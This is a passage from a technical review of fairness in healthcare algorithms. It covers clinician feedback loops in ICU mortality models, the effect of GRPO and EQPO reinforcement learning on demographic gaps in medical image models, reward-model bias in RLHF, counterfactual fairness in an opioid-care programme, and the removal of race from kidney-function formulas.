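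Like the upper-confidence-bound methods described earlier, L-UCBFair favours options with uncertain outcomes, and it gives fairness more weight whenever its estimates fall short of the target. After K runs, both the total reward lost and the total excess disparity are, with high probability, at most a constant times √K. Quadrupling the number of runs therefore doubles the limit on each total and halves the limit on the average per run. However, the guarantee doesn't rule out serious unfairness in early runs, when the algorithm is still learning on real people. The proof also assumes that rewards and changes in the population are linear functions of known features, which may not be true of a real population.

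R-TD3 adapts a standard deep RL method and has no guarantee. At step τ of H it minimises

(1 − τ/H) · loss + (τ/H) · disparity,

so it tolerates unfairness early on and cares almost only about fairness by the end.

Yin and colleagues tested both algorithms only on simulated populations, some of which used features from real data. A short-sighted policy that balanced accuracy and fairness in each round became less fair over time as the gap between the groups' qualification rates grew. The RL algorithms raised qualification rates in both groups. In one setting they did so by accepting fewer people at first, because the simulation assumed that easy acceptance made people less likely to become qualified. In medicine the opposite is often true, since treating more people now can leave fewer of them sick later. The results show that planning ahead can work better than balancing accuracy and fairness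 one round at a time, but they don't show that these policies would suit patients. The researchers note that only a trial on real populations could validate the approach, and that such a trial could raise serious ethical problems.

### When clinicians follow the model

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a feedback loop using 31,269 real intensive-care records. Its model predicts which patients will die. If it wrongly predicts death and doctors believe it, they may switch the patient from treatment to palliative care, and the patient dies. The prediction then looks correct in the patient's record, and the next model learns from that record.

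The simulation started with a model that wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. Whenever clinicians followed a wrong flag, the researchers changed that patient's outcome to death and then retrained the model. When clinicians fully trusted the model, its false positive rate kept climbing with each update. The AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random survivor. It could miss the problem, and in one experiment it stayed stable while false positives rose. A model trained on the earliest records and never updated outperformed one retrained every year, although the reverse was true without this feedback loop.

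The loop was weaker when clinicians followed the model only some of the time, and when retraining included the original records as well as the latest ones. Of the remedies Adam and colleagues tested, leaving out the records of all patients the model had flagged worked best.

These results assume full trust in the model, which is extreme. Of 1,000 patients, about 100 die, and the first model wrongly flags 180 of the 900 survivors. With full trust, those 180 would die too, and a hospital would surely notice if deaths nearly tripled. Adam and colleagues call their analysis a worst case. A group with more false alarms at the start would presumably collect more false labels, but they did not test this and report no results by patient group.

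Good care can distort the records in the opposite direction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a correct warning that a patient's blood pressure will drop. Doctors give fluids and prevent the drop, so the warning looks like a false alarm. A model retrained on such records could learn that similar patients are safe and stop warning about them. If doctors responded to warnings more often for one group, the model could stop warning about that group first.

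Accuracy after deployment is a poor guide to whether a model helps patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate while its use harms patients, and that a loss of accuracy can be a sign that it is helping them.

### Can retraining correct a bias?

A feedback loop does less damage if the records keep including people the model would otherwise overlook. For this reason, *Scaling the Queue* (2026), a study of complaints to New York City, proposes regularly escalating a random sample of low-priority cases. Hospitals can't discharge patients at random, but *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* uses ordinary variation in admissions as a substitute.

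When a hospital discharges a patient, it learns how risky it was to leave on that day, but not on any other. If it always discharges a group on day three, it never learns whether a fifth day would have helped. One paper studies a policy that discharges patients until a target number remain, starting with those who would gain least from staying. Patients stay longer on quiet days and leave sooner on busy ones, so the records eventually cover every length of stay. The paper proves that retraining on these records corrects a biased starting model, provided the model has the right form. If the same number of patients arrive every day, the bias can last forever.

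They also simulated 50 rounds of retraining using data from 17,947 patients at an Indiana hospital, starting with a model that underestimated Black patients' risk. The final prediction error was 0.095, compared with 0.121 and 0.123 for policies that discharged patients below a risk cut-off. After adjusting for baseline risk, the gap in readmission costs between Black and White patients was 38% to 63% smaller.

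Those figures make the results by race look better than they are. Predictions improved for both groups, but the gap in prediction error did not shrink (0.0113, against 0.0110 and 0.0114), even though the paper's discussion lists a smaller gap among the benefits. The gap in adjusted costs did narrow, but White patients had the higher costs. Black patients' unadjusted readmission costs were similar under all the policies.

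### Which links have researchers seen in care?

*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) noted that such feedback loops had appeared in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare. Researchers have since observed parts of the loop in clinical data. However, none of the studies described here measured whether the gap between patient groups grew as a clinical model in use was repeatedly retrained. The evidence that retraining can widen the gap comes from simulations and proofs.

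The best-documented link is that some patients get more tests than others. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) found that people with diabetes, high blood pressure or heart disease were tested more for chronic kidney disease and diagnosed earlier. The extra testing makes clinical sense, but a model trained on the records will underestimate the risk of patients who are tested less. Correcting for late diagnosis raised the estimated risks, especially for patients without diabetes.

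*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) measured how one update affected patients without tests. Developers added laboratory results to a model that flags the top 20% of visits by risk. Among admitted patients who had no laboratory results, the share flagged fell by 72% to 80% in every racial group. Patients on Medicaid fared worst, with a fall from 6.3% to 0.7%. Among admitted patients with laboratory results, the share flagged rose in every racial group. Keeping the old model and adding a term for the new results did not solve the problem, because tested patients still moved ahead of untested ones on the list. Changing how the alert list works mostly solved it. The study covers a single update, so it doesn't show whether patients who lost their alerts then got even fewer tests.

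Hashimoto and colleagues assume that people leave because an algorithm serves them badly. People also leave health programmes, as many women did in the Indian programme described earlier, but that doesn't show that they left for this reason.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) comes closest to tracking a deployed model by group over time. It includes logs from BEACON AI, a model that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure. The model relies partly on how recently clinicians ordered laboratory tests, as a sign of their concern, and its alarms may prompt them to order more. In early February 2026, the gap between men and women in how well it predicted circulatory failure peaked at 0.311 on the AUC scale and briefly triggered a statistical warning. This probably happened because each 18-day period contained too few patients for a reliable comparison.

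## Does reinforcement learning widen gaps in medical language and image models?

Developers also use RL to train language models that answer medical questions, including some that read scans and photographs. Here the policy is the model, and a group's value is how well the model does on that group's cases. Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025) write in *FairGRPO* that RL training inherits the biases in medical data and often amplifies them. This is plausible, but few studies have compared a model's gaps between patient groups before and after RL.

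### How RL trains a medical model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Developers then usually train it on worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) and finish with RL. *Med-V1* (2026) describes small models that check biomedical claims against evidence. They were trained in this order, with about 1.5 million examples in each of the last two stages.

In the RL stage, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a program scores each one. The simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *CURE-Med* (2026) adds rewards for replying in the language of the question and for following a set format. In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that current methods mainly reward correctness, while medicine has several objectives. None of these rewards depends on which patients the model's correct answers are about.

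The method behind most of the work described here is GRPO, which scores each answer against the other answers to the same prompt. If the rewards for one prompt are r₁, …, r_G, the *advantage* of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

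### Do larger groups dominate the training?

GRPO weights every prompt about equally, so a group with 100 times as many prompts contributes roughly 100 times as much to the *gradient*, the combined adjustment to the model. Dai and colleagues argue that the model therefore improves quickly for the majority while its performance for the minority stagnates.

The arithmetic is right, but it also applies to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which averages over examples too. As with the pooled treatment records discussed earlier, the imbalance matters mainly when the groups' cases require different judgements. If pneumonia looks the same on men's and women's X-rays, a model trained mostly on men's X-rays will learn most of what it needs to read women's.

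### Prompts that teach nothing

GRPO has another property that could affect groups differently. When all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With eight answers per prompt, all eight get the same reward 66% of the time when the success rate is 0.05 or 0.95, but less than 1% of the time when it is 0.5. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small model trained on questions in one language got identical rewards within every set of answers at all five logged steps, so the gradient was zero at each of those steps.

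The formula treats easy and hard cases alike, but the easy cases that drop out are ones the model already gets right, while the hard ones stay wrong. Whether this widens a gap depends on the model's initial success rate for each group. Suppose it starts at 50% for group A and 5% for group B. The model then learns from almost all of A's prompts but only about a third of B's, so A should pull further ahead. If the model instead starts at 95% for A and 50% for B, most of the useful prompts come from B, which should catch up.

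Generating more answers per prompt helps with hard cases. At a success rate of 0.05, generating 32 answers would cut the share of wasted prompts from 66% to 19%. But more answers don't help if the model never finds the right one. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (2026), a study of models that read medical images, found that RL works best when a right answer already turns up among several attempts. RL mainly makes the model more likely to give that answer the first time, whereas supervised fine-tuning extends the range of cases the model can get right in any attempt. A group whose cases the model mostly can't get right would therefore gain little from RL alone.

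### Giving small and struggling groups more weight

Dai and colleagues' remedy, first released as FairGRPO and later renamed EQPO, changes how much each prompt counts. It divides each advantage by

T = √N · r̄,

where N is the number of samples from the patient's group in the current round of training and r̄ is the group's average reward. EQPO applies the same formula to each dataset as a whole, then rescales the results so that the overall strength of the signal stays about the same.

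Suppose a round includes 400 X-rays from one group, with a success rate of 80%, and 16 from another, with a success rate of 40%. T is 16 for the larger group and 1.6 for the smaller one, so each X-ray from the smaller group counts ten times as much as one from the larger group. The smaller group's share of the training signal rises from 4% to 29%.

If the groups are equally difficult and differ in size by 100 to 1, the smaller group's share of the signal rises from 1/101, or 1.0%, to 1/(1 + √100), or 9.1%. Dai and colleagues take this as the group's share of the total improvement. This assumes that each group improves in proportion to its share of the signal, and that the signal stays about equally strong however accurate the model is. The second assumption fails for prompts on which all the answers agree, because their advantages are zero and remain zero under any weighting.

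Many medical records lack demographic labels. For these, EQPO lists the rewards of the answers to each prompt and uses a standard clustering method to group prompts with similar lists. It then gives more weight to small or difficult clusters. However, the main experiments used rewards of 0 or 1, and the order of the answers is arbitrary, so the only useful information in each list is how many answers were right. The clusters are therefore likely to separate easy cases from hard ones, which may not match groups of patients. Dai and colleagues found that some clusters consisted largely of elderly patients, but warn that clusters could reflect the scanner or the hospital.

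### What EQPO changed

The experiments used seven public datasets with about 280,000 images: chest X-rays, brain CT scans, mammograms, lung ultrasound and three collections of skin images. The largest had 212,000 images and the smallest 362. Dai and colleagues compared patients by sex and in four age bands, but not by race. They trained three base models: QoQ-Med3-8B, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B and MedGemma-4B.

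The main measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most cases of a condition without raising many false alarms. The table shows the gap between the best- and worst-served groups under ordinary GRPO and under EQPO. Gaps in rates are in percentage points.

| Measure | QoQ-Med3 | Qwen-2.5-VL | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in F1 | 0.092 → 0.053 | 0.097 → 0.045 | 0.080 → 0.072 |
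| Gap in true positive rate (equal opportunity) | 10.4 → 5.5 | 9.1 → 5.5 | 6.5 → 6.7 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 8.5 → 5.2 | 4.6 → 4.4 | 4.8 → 5.3 |
| Gap in share of positive diagnoses that are wrong (predictive parity) | 16.6 → 22.7 | 11.4 → 16.8 | 22.4 → 11.7 |
| Average F1 | 0.301 → 0.302 | 0.255 → 0.265 | 0.312 → 0.322 |

EQPO reduced the F1 gap by 42.7% on QoQ-Med3, 54% on Qwen-2.5-VL and 9% on MedGemma, and average performance rose slightly. But predictive parity got worse on two of the three models, so the reliability of a positive diagnosis varied more between groups. On MedGemma, the gaps in true and false positive rates both grew a little. The original paper reports a 23.8% improvement in equal opportunity on that model, but that is relative to REINFORCE++, another RL method, and ordinary GRPO did slightly better than EQPO.

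The F1 gap sometimes narrowed partly because groups that had been ahead did worse. In one of the skin collections, HAM10000, F1 rose from 0.222 to 0.309 for patients aged 51–75 but fell from 0.383 to 0.302 for those aged 18–25 and from 0.262 to 0.186 for those aged 26–50. Across all the datasets, 25 of 33 patient groups did better than under GRPO.

A small gap can also mean that a model has learned almost nothing. On another skin collection, ISIC-2020, Qwen-2.5-VL trained with GRPO had a true positive rate, averaged over malignant and benign lesions, of 0.500 in every age group. A model that called every lesion benign would miss every cancer but get the same score, with an equal-opportunity gap of zero.

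Further tests on QoQ-Med3 help show which part of EQPO matters. Weighting the datasets but not the patient groups left the F1 gap at 0.092, so balancing the datasets doesn't explain the improvement. Clustering by reward, with demographic labels hidden, reduced the gap to 0.072. Random clusters achieved more than half of that reduction, bringing the gap to 0.081. The tables give no margins of error, so some of these differences could be chance. On MedGemma, the version without labels widened the F1 gap from 0.080 to 0.107, although it had the highest average F1 of any method.

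### Did the gap grow under ordinary GRPO?

The results so far compare EQPO with GRPO, so they don't show whether GRPO widened gaps between patient groups. Showing that would require a comparison with the same model before RL, which Dai and colleagues' tables don't include.

According to the paper's abstract, fairness deteriorated under the other RL methods as training went on. The description of the training curves supports a weaker claim, that GRPO had a larger F1 gap than EQPO and that the difference between their gaps kept growing. This could happen even if GRPO's gap stayed level or shrank, as long as EQPO's shrank faster. The mathematical argument doesn't settle the question either, because it assumes that all groups start out equal, so any later difference counts as growth.

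The paper's results for other RL methods give a reason to doubt that GRPO's way of comparing answers is what widens gaps, because GRPO had the largest F1 gap of three methods on one model and the smallest on the other. On Qwen-2.5-VL, the gap was 0.097 for GRPO, 0.065 for REINFORCE++ and 0.071 for RLOO. On MedGemma, it was 0.080 for GRPO, 0.103 for REINFORCE++ and 0.117 for RLOO. The fairness methods that Dai and colleagues added to GRPO for comparison, resampling and distributionally robust optimisation, also narrowed the F1 gap on Qwen-2.5-VL but not on MedGemma.

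### Whose preferences does the reward reflect?

A program can mark a diagnosis right or wrong, but not advice about living with diabetes. For open-ended answers, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a *reward model* to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This is RL from human feedback. The reward model r usually minimises

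−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where people preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ for prompt x, and σ converts the difference in reward into a probability.

Suppose 80% of raters prefer a brief answer and 20% a detailed one. The reward model fits their choices best when it scores the brief answer higher by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The minority's choices make this difference smaller but don't reverse it, so a model that only maximises the reward always gives the brief answer.

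Developers often penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, with a weight β. If the model initially gave both answers equally often, its best policy under this penalty favours the brief one by odds of 4^(1/β) to 1. These odds match the raters' 80:20 split when β = 1, but exceed a million to one when β = 0.1.

Disagreement like this isn't always a mistake. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that people's judgements vary with culture, expertise, demographics and fatigue, and that some tasks may have no single correct preference.

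The maximin remedy fits a separate reward model for each group of raters, then trains the language model to raise the lowest average reward among the groups. In the invented example below, group 1 makes up 80% of people, and the scores measure how satisfied each group would be.

| Style of answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.1 |
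| Detailed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.2 |
| Brief, with the reasons below | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

Maximising the average selects the brief answer, while maximin selects the compromise, which has an average satisfaction 0.12 lower. The example assumes that scores are comparable between groups. A real reward model has no natural zero, since adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt leaves its predictions unchanged. Developers would therefore need to put the groups on a common scale to tell which is worse off. They would also need to know which group each rater belongs to and have enough raters in each.

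*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead requires the reward model to predict people's preferences equally well across groups. If two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, a single reward model can do this only by favouring neither.

Maximin makes more sense for matters of taste than of fact. If one group of raters prefers medically wrong advice, giving their preference more weight could harm the patients it is meant to help.

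### A model before and after RL

None of the 2026 studies described here measures a medical model's gaps between patient groups both before and after RL. The closest is *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), in which Demir, Shen and colleagues studied a small general-purpose model. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts that mention no people. Then they trained it with GRPO on pairs of prompts that differ only in describing someone as black or white, or as female or male, where the difference should not affect the answer. Of the 1,737 pairs they built, 881 came from HealthBench, a set of health questions.

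Ordinary GRPO made the answers more helpful, as scored by a reward model, but also made them depend more on race and sex. Of the five versions of training in the study, it had the largest gap on DiscrimEval, which tests yes/no decisions about people who differ only in their demographics. Three other language models also gave its open-ended answers the lowest scores of the five, including for consistency of advice and tone.

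The reward model was part of the cause. Demir and colleagues gave it identical answers and changed only the person described in the prompt. It scored the answer higher for the white person in 69% of comparisons and for the man in 74%. This preference matters less than it seems, because GRPO compares answers only within a prompt, so a bonus that applies equally to all of them cancels out. The reward model also gave a smaller bonus to answers written for the person in the prompt, and that bonus doesn't cancel. Answers written for a white person gained 0.33 when the prompt described a white person instead of a black one, while answers written for a black person gained only 0.15. GRPO therefore rewarded the model for tailoring its answers to race even when race was irrelevant.

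The most successful fix compares answers written for a man with answers written for a woman under the same prompt, so any difference in score comes from the answers. It changes words such as "he" to "she" in the man's answers and checks whether they score as well for the woman as the answers written for her. All the fixes slowed the growth in bias, but none prevented it.

This is good evidence that RL *can* amplify a difference, because the study compares the model with itself before RL. But the baseline is unusual because Demir and colleagues deliberately made the starting model as neutral as they could, and they describe it as unhelpful. As in the earlier student-grades example, differences are likely to grow from a baseline like this. The researchers didn't test whether supervised training to the same level of helpfulness would also have increased them. The study also measures whether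 answers differ, not whether one group's health suffers.

RL can also narrow gaps when the model is rewarded for doing so. *BiasGRPO* uses a version of GRPO with a reward model designed to reduce bias.

Finished models don't always show a gap. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, some with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The models rated patients' pain and decided on opioids in cases that differed only in the patient's race and sex, which were stated or implied by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, all but one of the 238 differences in pain ratings were shown to be within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise, so they don't rule out a difference.

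The choice of model mattered far more. Depending on the model, the same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. An earlier study of the same cases had found significant differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate today's post-training methods. Too much else has changed since then to attribute the improvement to RL, but the history doesn't suggest that post-training inevitably makes this bias worse.

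Findings about pain can't be assumed to hold across all of medicine. Young and Matthews cite FairMedQA, a test of twelve models on medical questions, which found accuracy differences of 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups. Their own test also asked for short, structured answers. Demir and colleagues found that one of their fixes did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse in open-ended answers, so a short format could miss differences in tone or advice.

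### Biases that don't come from RL

Other stages of training can also change a gap. *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning and measured the largest accuracy gap between ethnic groups. The gap was 3.95 percentage points before training and 3.80 after ordinary fine-tuning. Giving smaller groups more weight reduced it to 1.17 points, but a direct penalty on the gap increased it to 6.04. These figures are weak evidence about diagnosis because the starting model, which had an untrained output layer, was right only 50.15% of the time, and training raised this to only about 53%.

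Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, tries to determine which of a model's biases come from its training text and which the model adds. ClinicalBERT learned to fill in missing words in hospital notes, without RL. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, varied the patient's race and sex, and recorded the probability the model assigned to words such as "refused" and "agreed". Soetan then checked whether each difference between groups went in the same direction as in the notes.

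Of 32 significant differences, 21 ran in the opposite direction from those in the notes. For example, "refused" appears in the notes 15.4 times per 10,000 words for Black patients and 7.8 times for White patients, yet the model assigned the word a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Soetan concludes that the model generates most of the bias itself, and that rebalancing the training data would probably not be enough to remove it.

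The evidence for that conclusion is thin. If the directions were random, about half would contradict the notes, and 21 or more of the 32 would do so about 5.5% of the time. Some of the word counts must also be very small. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of about 4.76 per 10,000, which suggests a sample of roughly 2,100 words, where one extra use could reverse a direction. The paper also gives two sets of rates for "compliance", one higher for Black patients and the other higher for White patients. Soetan calls these reversals "amplification", but a reversed difference isn't a larger one. For "refused", the model failed to reproduce a pattern that could itself prejudice doctors against Black patients.

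The wording of a prompt can also lead models to add demographic details. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) gave 47 models medical questions with and without an added sentence asking them to consider equity. With that sentence, the share of answers that added a demographic detail missing from the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%, and it rose in every model. A sentence of similar length about evidence-based reasoning had far less effect.

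About 91% of these additions were general statements rather than claims about the patient, such as that a disease is more common in one group, and many were true. In 0.71% of answers to the equity prompt, the models assigned the patient a characteristic that had not been stated. In 2.4%, the added material changed the model's answer, nearly always to a wrong one. One model had correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis, a painless inflammation of the thyroid, in a 40-year-old woman. After the equity sentence was added, it discussed disease rates in Black and Hispanic women and switched to Hashimoto's thyroiditis.

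Overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%. The rate of additions ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the sentence's wording, so a hospital that wants its model to consider equity can reduce the problem by testing the wording first.

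## Does hiding race or sex from the algorithm help?

The simplest way to stop a policy from treating patients differently because of their race or sex is to leave those facts out of its inputs. Two patients with otherwise identical records then get identical care. This takes almost no effort, and a hospital can verify it by reading the list of inputs. It may also stop an algorithm from copying past discrimination, since without this information it can't directly learn that doctors used to give a group less care.

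In *Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, Were, Li and colleagues (2025) call this approach "fairness through unawareness". They warn that relying on it alone can make a model less fair if race is linked to health differences that the other inputs don't capture.

### How a hidden attribute can still affect care

The algorithm in PowerED, the opioid programme, already left out sex and ethnicity, according to Piette and colleagues. Wang and colleagues, some of whom worked on PowerED, argue that a policy that leaves out such traits can still be unfair.

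Ethnicity has a direct effect if the policy uses it to choose different contacts for patients with the same pain scores. It has an indirect effect if it changes the scores. Suppose Hispanic patients rate the same pain 2 points lower on a ten-point scale than other patients do, so a Hispanic patient reports 5 where a non-Hispanic patient would report 7. If the policy has a counsellor call anyone who reports 6 or more, only the non-Hispanic patient gets a call. Hiding ethnicity from the policy can't fix this, because the policy doesn't use it.

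Wang and colleagues tested the indirect effect in simulations of 1,000 patients modelled on PowerED. They added a constant to one group's pain scores and trained a policy without data on group membership. The larger the constant, the more the policy's decisions depended on the patient's group.

### Four policies for the opioid programme

They then compared four policies using the records of 207 PowerED patients over 12 weeks. One policy took a sensitive attribute as input, one did not, one used their own method for counterfactual fairness, and one chose contacts at random. The state consisted of each patient's weekly pain score and a score for how much pain interfered with daily life. The unfairness score is the share of weekly decisions that would have been different if the patient had belonged to the other group. They ran the comparison separately for each attribute, so the last column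 gives a range.

| Policy | Education | Age | Sex | Ethnicity | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute included | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 56.9–57.3 |
| Attribute hidden | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 57.0–57.2 |
| Counterfactually fair | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 56.9–57.1 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56.5–56.7 |

Hiding the attribute removed most of the unfairness for education, age and sex, but only about half of it for ethnicity. This is consistent with the idea that Hispanic patients under-report pain. However, PowerED had only ten Hispanic patients, so the ethnicity figures are weak evidence. The counterfactual method lowered the unfairness scores by a further 0.01 to 0.05.

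The policy that used the attributes gave more treatment to younger, more educated, non-Hispanic and male patients. Favouring more educated patients probably directed help away from those who needed it more, because only 23% of the patients with the highest misuse scores at enrolment had been to college, compared with 51% of those with the lowest.

Fairness reduced the total reward very little here, but the learned policies were barely better than choosing at random. The weekly reward was 7 minus the risk score, so it could not exceed 6. Each week counted 0.9 times as much as the week before, and the total had no end date, so a perfect result would be 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. All the learned policies scored close to 57 and choosing at random scored about 56.6, a difference of roughly 0.05 points a week on the seven-point risk scale. Patients already had the best possible risk score in 81% of the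 weeks with data, so no policy had much room to improve.

The policy that had access to patients' sex would have changed 61% of its decisions if their sex had been different, but it gained almost nothing from this information. If three types of contact have nearly the same predicted result, small errors in the estimates determine which one the policy picks, and those errors can differ by group. The high unfairness scores may therefore come partly from noise rather than from anything the policy learned about men and women.

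In Wang and colleagues' fully simulated data, where the attribute strongly affected rewards, the policy with access to it earned noticeably more reward than the fair one. They suggest that a programme could mix the two policies to choose how much reward to give up for fairness.

The study estimates the policies' value from stored records, and only for all patients together, so it doesn't show how any of them would affect gaps in opioid misuse. Even if calls are assigned fairly, patients may not receive them equally, since patients in the trial completed only 59% of the live calls that PowerED assigned.

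### Estimating what a patient would have reported

Wang and colleagues' method changes the records before training:

1. Fit a model that predicts next week's pain scores and this week's reward from the patient's current pain scores, type of contact and group.
2. For the first week, work out how far the patient's score is from the average for their own group. Add the same amount to the other group's average.
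3. For each later week, work out how far the patient's score is from the model's prediction. Add that amount to the prediction for the same patient in the other group, assuming the same contacts.
4. Use the real and estimated scores side by side as the patient's state. Average the real and estimated rewards, weighted by the groups' shares of all patients.
5. Train an ordinary offline RL algorithm on the new records.

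If μ is the model's prediction, z the patient's group and z′ the other group, the third step estimates the score in week t as

ŝ_t(z′) = s_t − μ(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, z) + μ(ŝ_{t−1}(z′), a_{t−1}, z′),

where s is the patient's real score and a is the contact. Each week's estimate builds on the previous one, because earlier pain affects later pain.

Suppose Hispanic patients report an average first-week pain score of 4 and other patients report 6. A Hispanic patient who reports 5 is one point above average, so the method estimates that this patient would have reported 7 if they were not Hispanic. The patient's state is (5, 7). A non-Hispanic patient who reports 7 also has the state (5, 7), so both patients get the same contact.

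A non-Hispanic patient who reports 5 has the state (3, 5) and may get a different contact from the Hispanic patient who reports 5. The method therefore uses ethnicity instead of hiding it. The programme needs each patient's ethnicity to calculate the state, and it has to store the previous week's estimates.

The estimates depend on several assumptions, including *additive noise*, which means that a patient's distance from the prediction would be the same in either group. If Hispanic patients' answers varied only half as much as other patients', one point above their average would correspond to two points above the other patients' average, but the method would still use one point.

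*No unmeasured confounding* means that nothing missing from the records affected both the choice of contact and what happened next. Wang and colleagues argue that this holds for PowerED because an algorithm chose the contacts using only recorded information. But that algorithm also used misuse scores from enrolment, which predict later risk, and the state in their analysis includes only the two pain scores. Leaving out the misuse scores could distort the estimated effect of each contact.

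The method's most consequential assumption is that its causal model is right. It treats the whole average difference between the groups as an effect of ethnicity that decisions should ignore. This makes sense if Hispanic patients under-report pain. But if non-Hispanic patients really are in more pain, perhaps because they do heavier work, the method would treat a real 7 like a real 5 and ignore their greater need. Simply hiding ethnicity would work better in that case. Pain reports alone can't show which case applies.

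The unfairness scores can't reveal such a mistake either. Wang and colleagues calculated them with a similar model trained on the same programme's data, so any wrong causal assumptions in the method would also be in the test.

The method also doesn't require the policy to make up for past shortfalls, such as too few calls to a patient in the first month. Wang and colleagues describe a stricter definition that would require this, but it would reduce the total reward further.

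### Which other facts should the algorithm see?

*Investigating Gender Fairness in Machine Learning-driven Personalized Care for Chronic Pain* (Gajane, Newman and colleagues, 2024) found that results for men and women can differ even when an algorithm never sees gender. The study used data from an earlier trial in which an RL system chose weekly therapy for veterans with back pain. The options were a recorded message, a 15-minute call with a therapist or a 45-minute call. The reward combined changes in step counts with patients' reports of how much pain interfered with their lives, minus a small penalty for the therapist's time.

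The algorithm could use up to eight pieces of information, none of them gender. The researchers tried leaving out different items and ran each version 100 times on 50,000 simulated patient interactions.

| Information left out | Average reward, men | Average reward, women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.446 | 0.457 |
| Both questions on pain interference | 0.434 | 0.416 |
| Interference with enjoyment of life | 0.439 | 0.427 |
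| Interference with general activity | 0.442 | 0.430 |
| Both questions on sleep | 0.455 | 0.458 |
| Days on which the patient met the step goal | 0.439 | 0.426 |

With all eight items, women did slightly better than men. Without the two questions on pain interference, men lost 0.012 and women lost 0.041, so women did worse. Leaving out the sleep questions gave the highest rewards and no significant difference between men and women, so there was no trade-off between fairness and performance in this case.

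The differences are small, at most 0.018, and the paper says their clinical importance is unclear. The p-values for the five significant differences, from 0.012 to 0.047, are weaker evidence than they seem because they come from comparing 100 runs of a simulation. More runs would make them smaller without adding any patients. The simulated interactions came from the records of 168 veterans, only about 21 of whom were women. The researchers also tried other sets of information and selected these six because they were especially informative. The results show that the choice of inputs can change a gender gap, but they are poor evidence about which questions a real pain programme should ask.

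Gajane and colleagues also propose an algorithm, NestedRecommendation, that learns which information to use. For each patient, one bandit picks a set of information and a second bandit uses that set to pick a treatment. The result updates both. The first bandit uses *Thompson sampling*, which draws a plausible score for each set based on the results so far and picks the set with the highest score. In the experiments, sets scored well for a high average reward and a small gap between men and women, weighted equally.

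Clinicians can supply the starting beliefs. When these beliefs were roughly right, the algorithm picked the best set in 56% of the first 10,000 interactions, compared with 46% when they were too pessimistic. In both cases, it eventually picked the best set every time. But the RL arm of the original trial supplied data on only 168 patients, with up to ten weekly sessions each. A trial of that size would end after at most 1,680 interactions, while the algorithm was still learning.

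An algorithm may need data on an attribute even if it doesn't use that attribute in individual decisions. NestedRecommendation never uses gender to choose a patient's treatment, but it needs gender to be recorded so it can check whether men and women are doing equally well.

### What happened when kidney medicine removed race

Many clinical tools adjust their results for race. The Markup (2025) reports that 42 risk calculators and five laboratory results, among other tools, still did so in March 2025. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have stopped making this adjustment. These tools are mostly fixed formulas, not RL policies, but they show how removing an attribute from the inputs affects patients.

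The clearest evidence comes from kidney transplants. Doctors use a laboratory test and a formula to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. The old formulas raised the estimate for Black patients, by 16% to 21% according to The Root. In the US, patients who are not yet on dialysis start building up waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have had an adjusted one of about 21 or 22, and so would have had to get sicker before starting to build up waiting time.

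National guidelines dropped race from the formula for kidney transplant listing in 2021. From 2023, transplant centres also had to identify Black patients whom the old formula had delayed and restore their lost waiting time. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* summarises a study of all US kidney transplants from January 2022 to June 2025. More than 21,000 patients got waiting time back, an average of 1.7 years each. Among Black patients, the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings.

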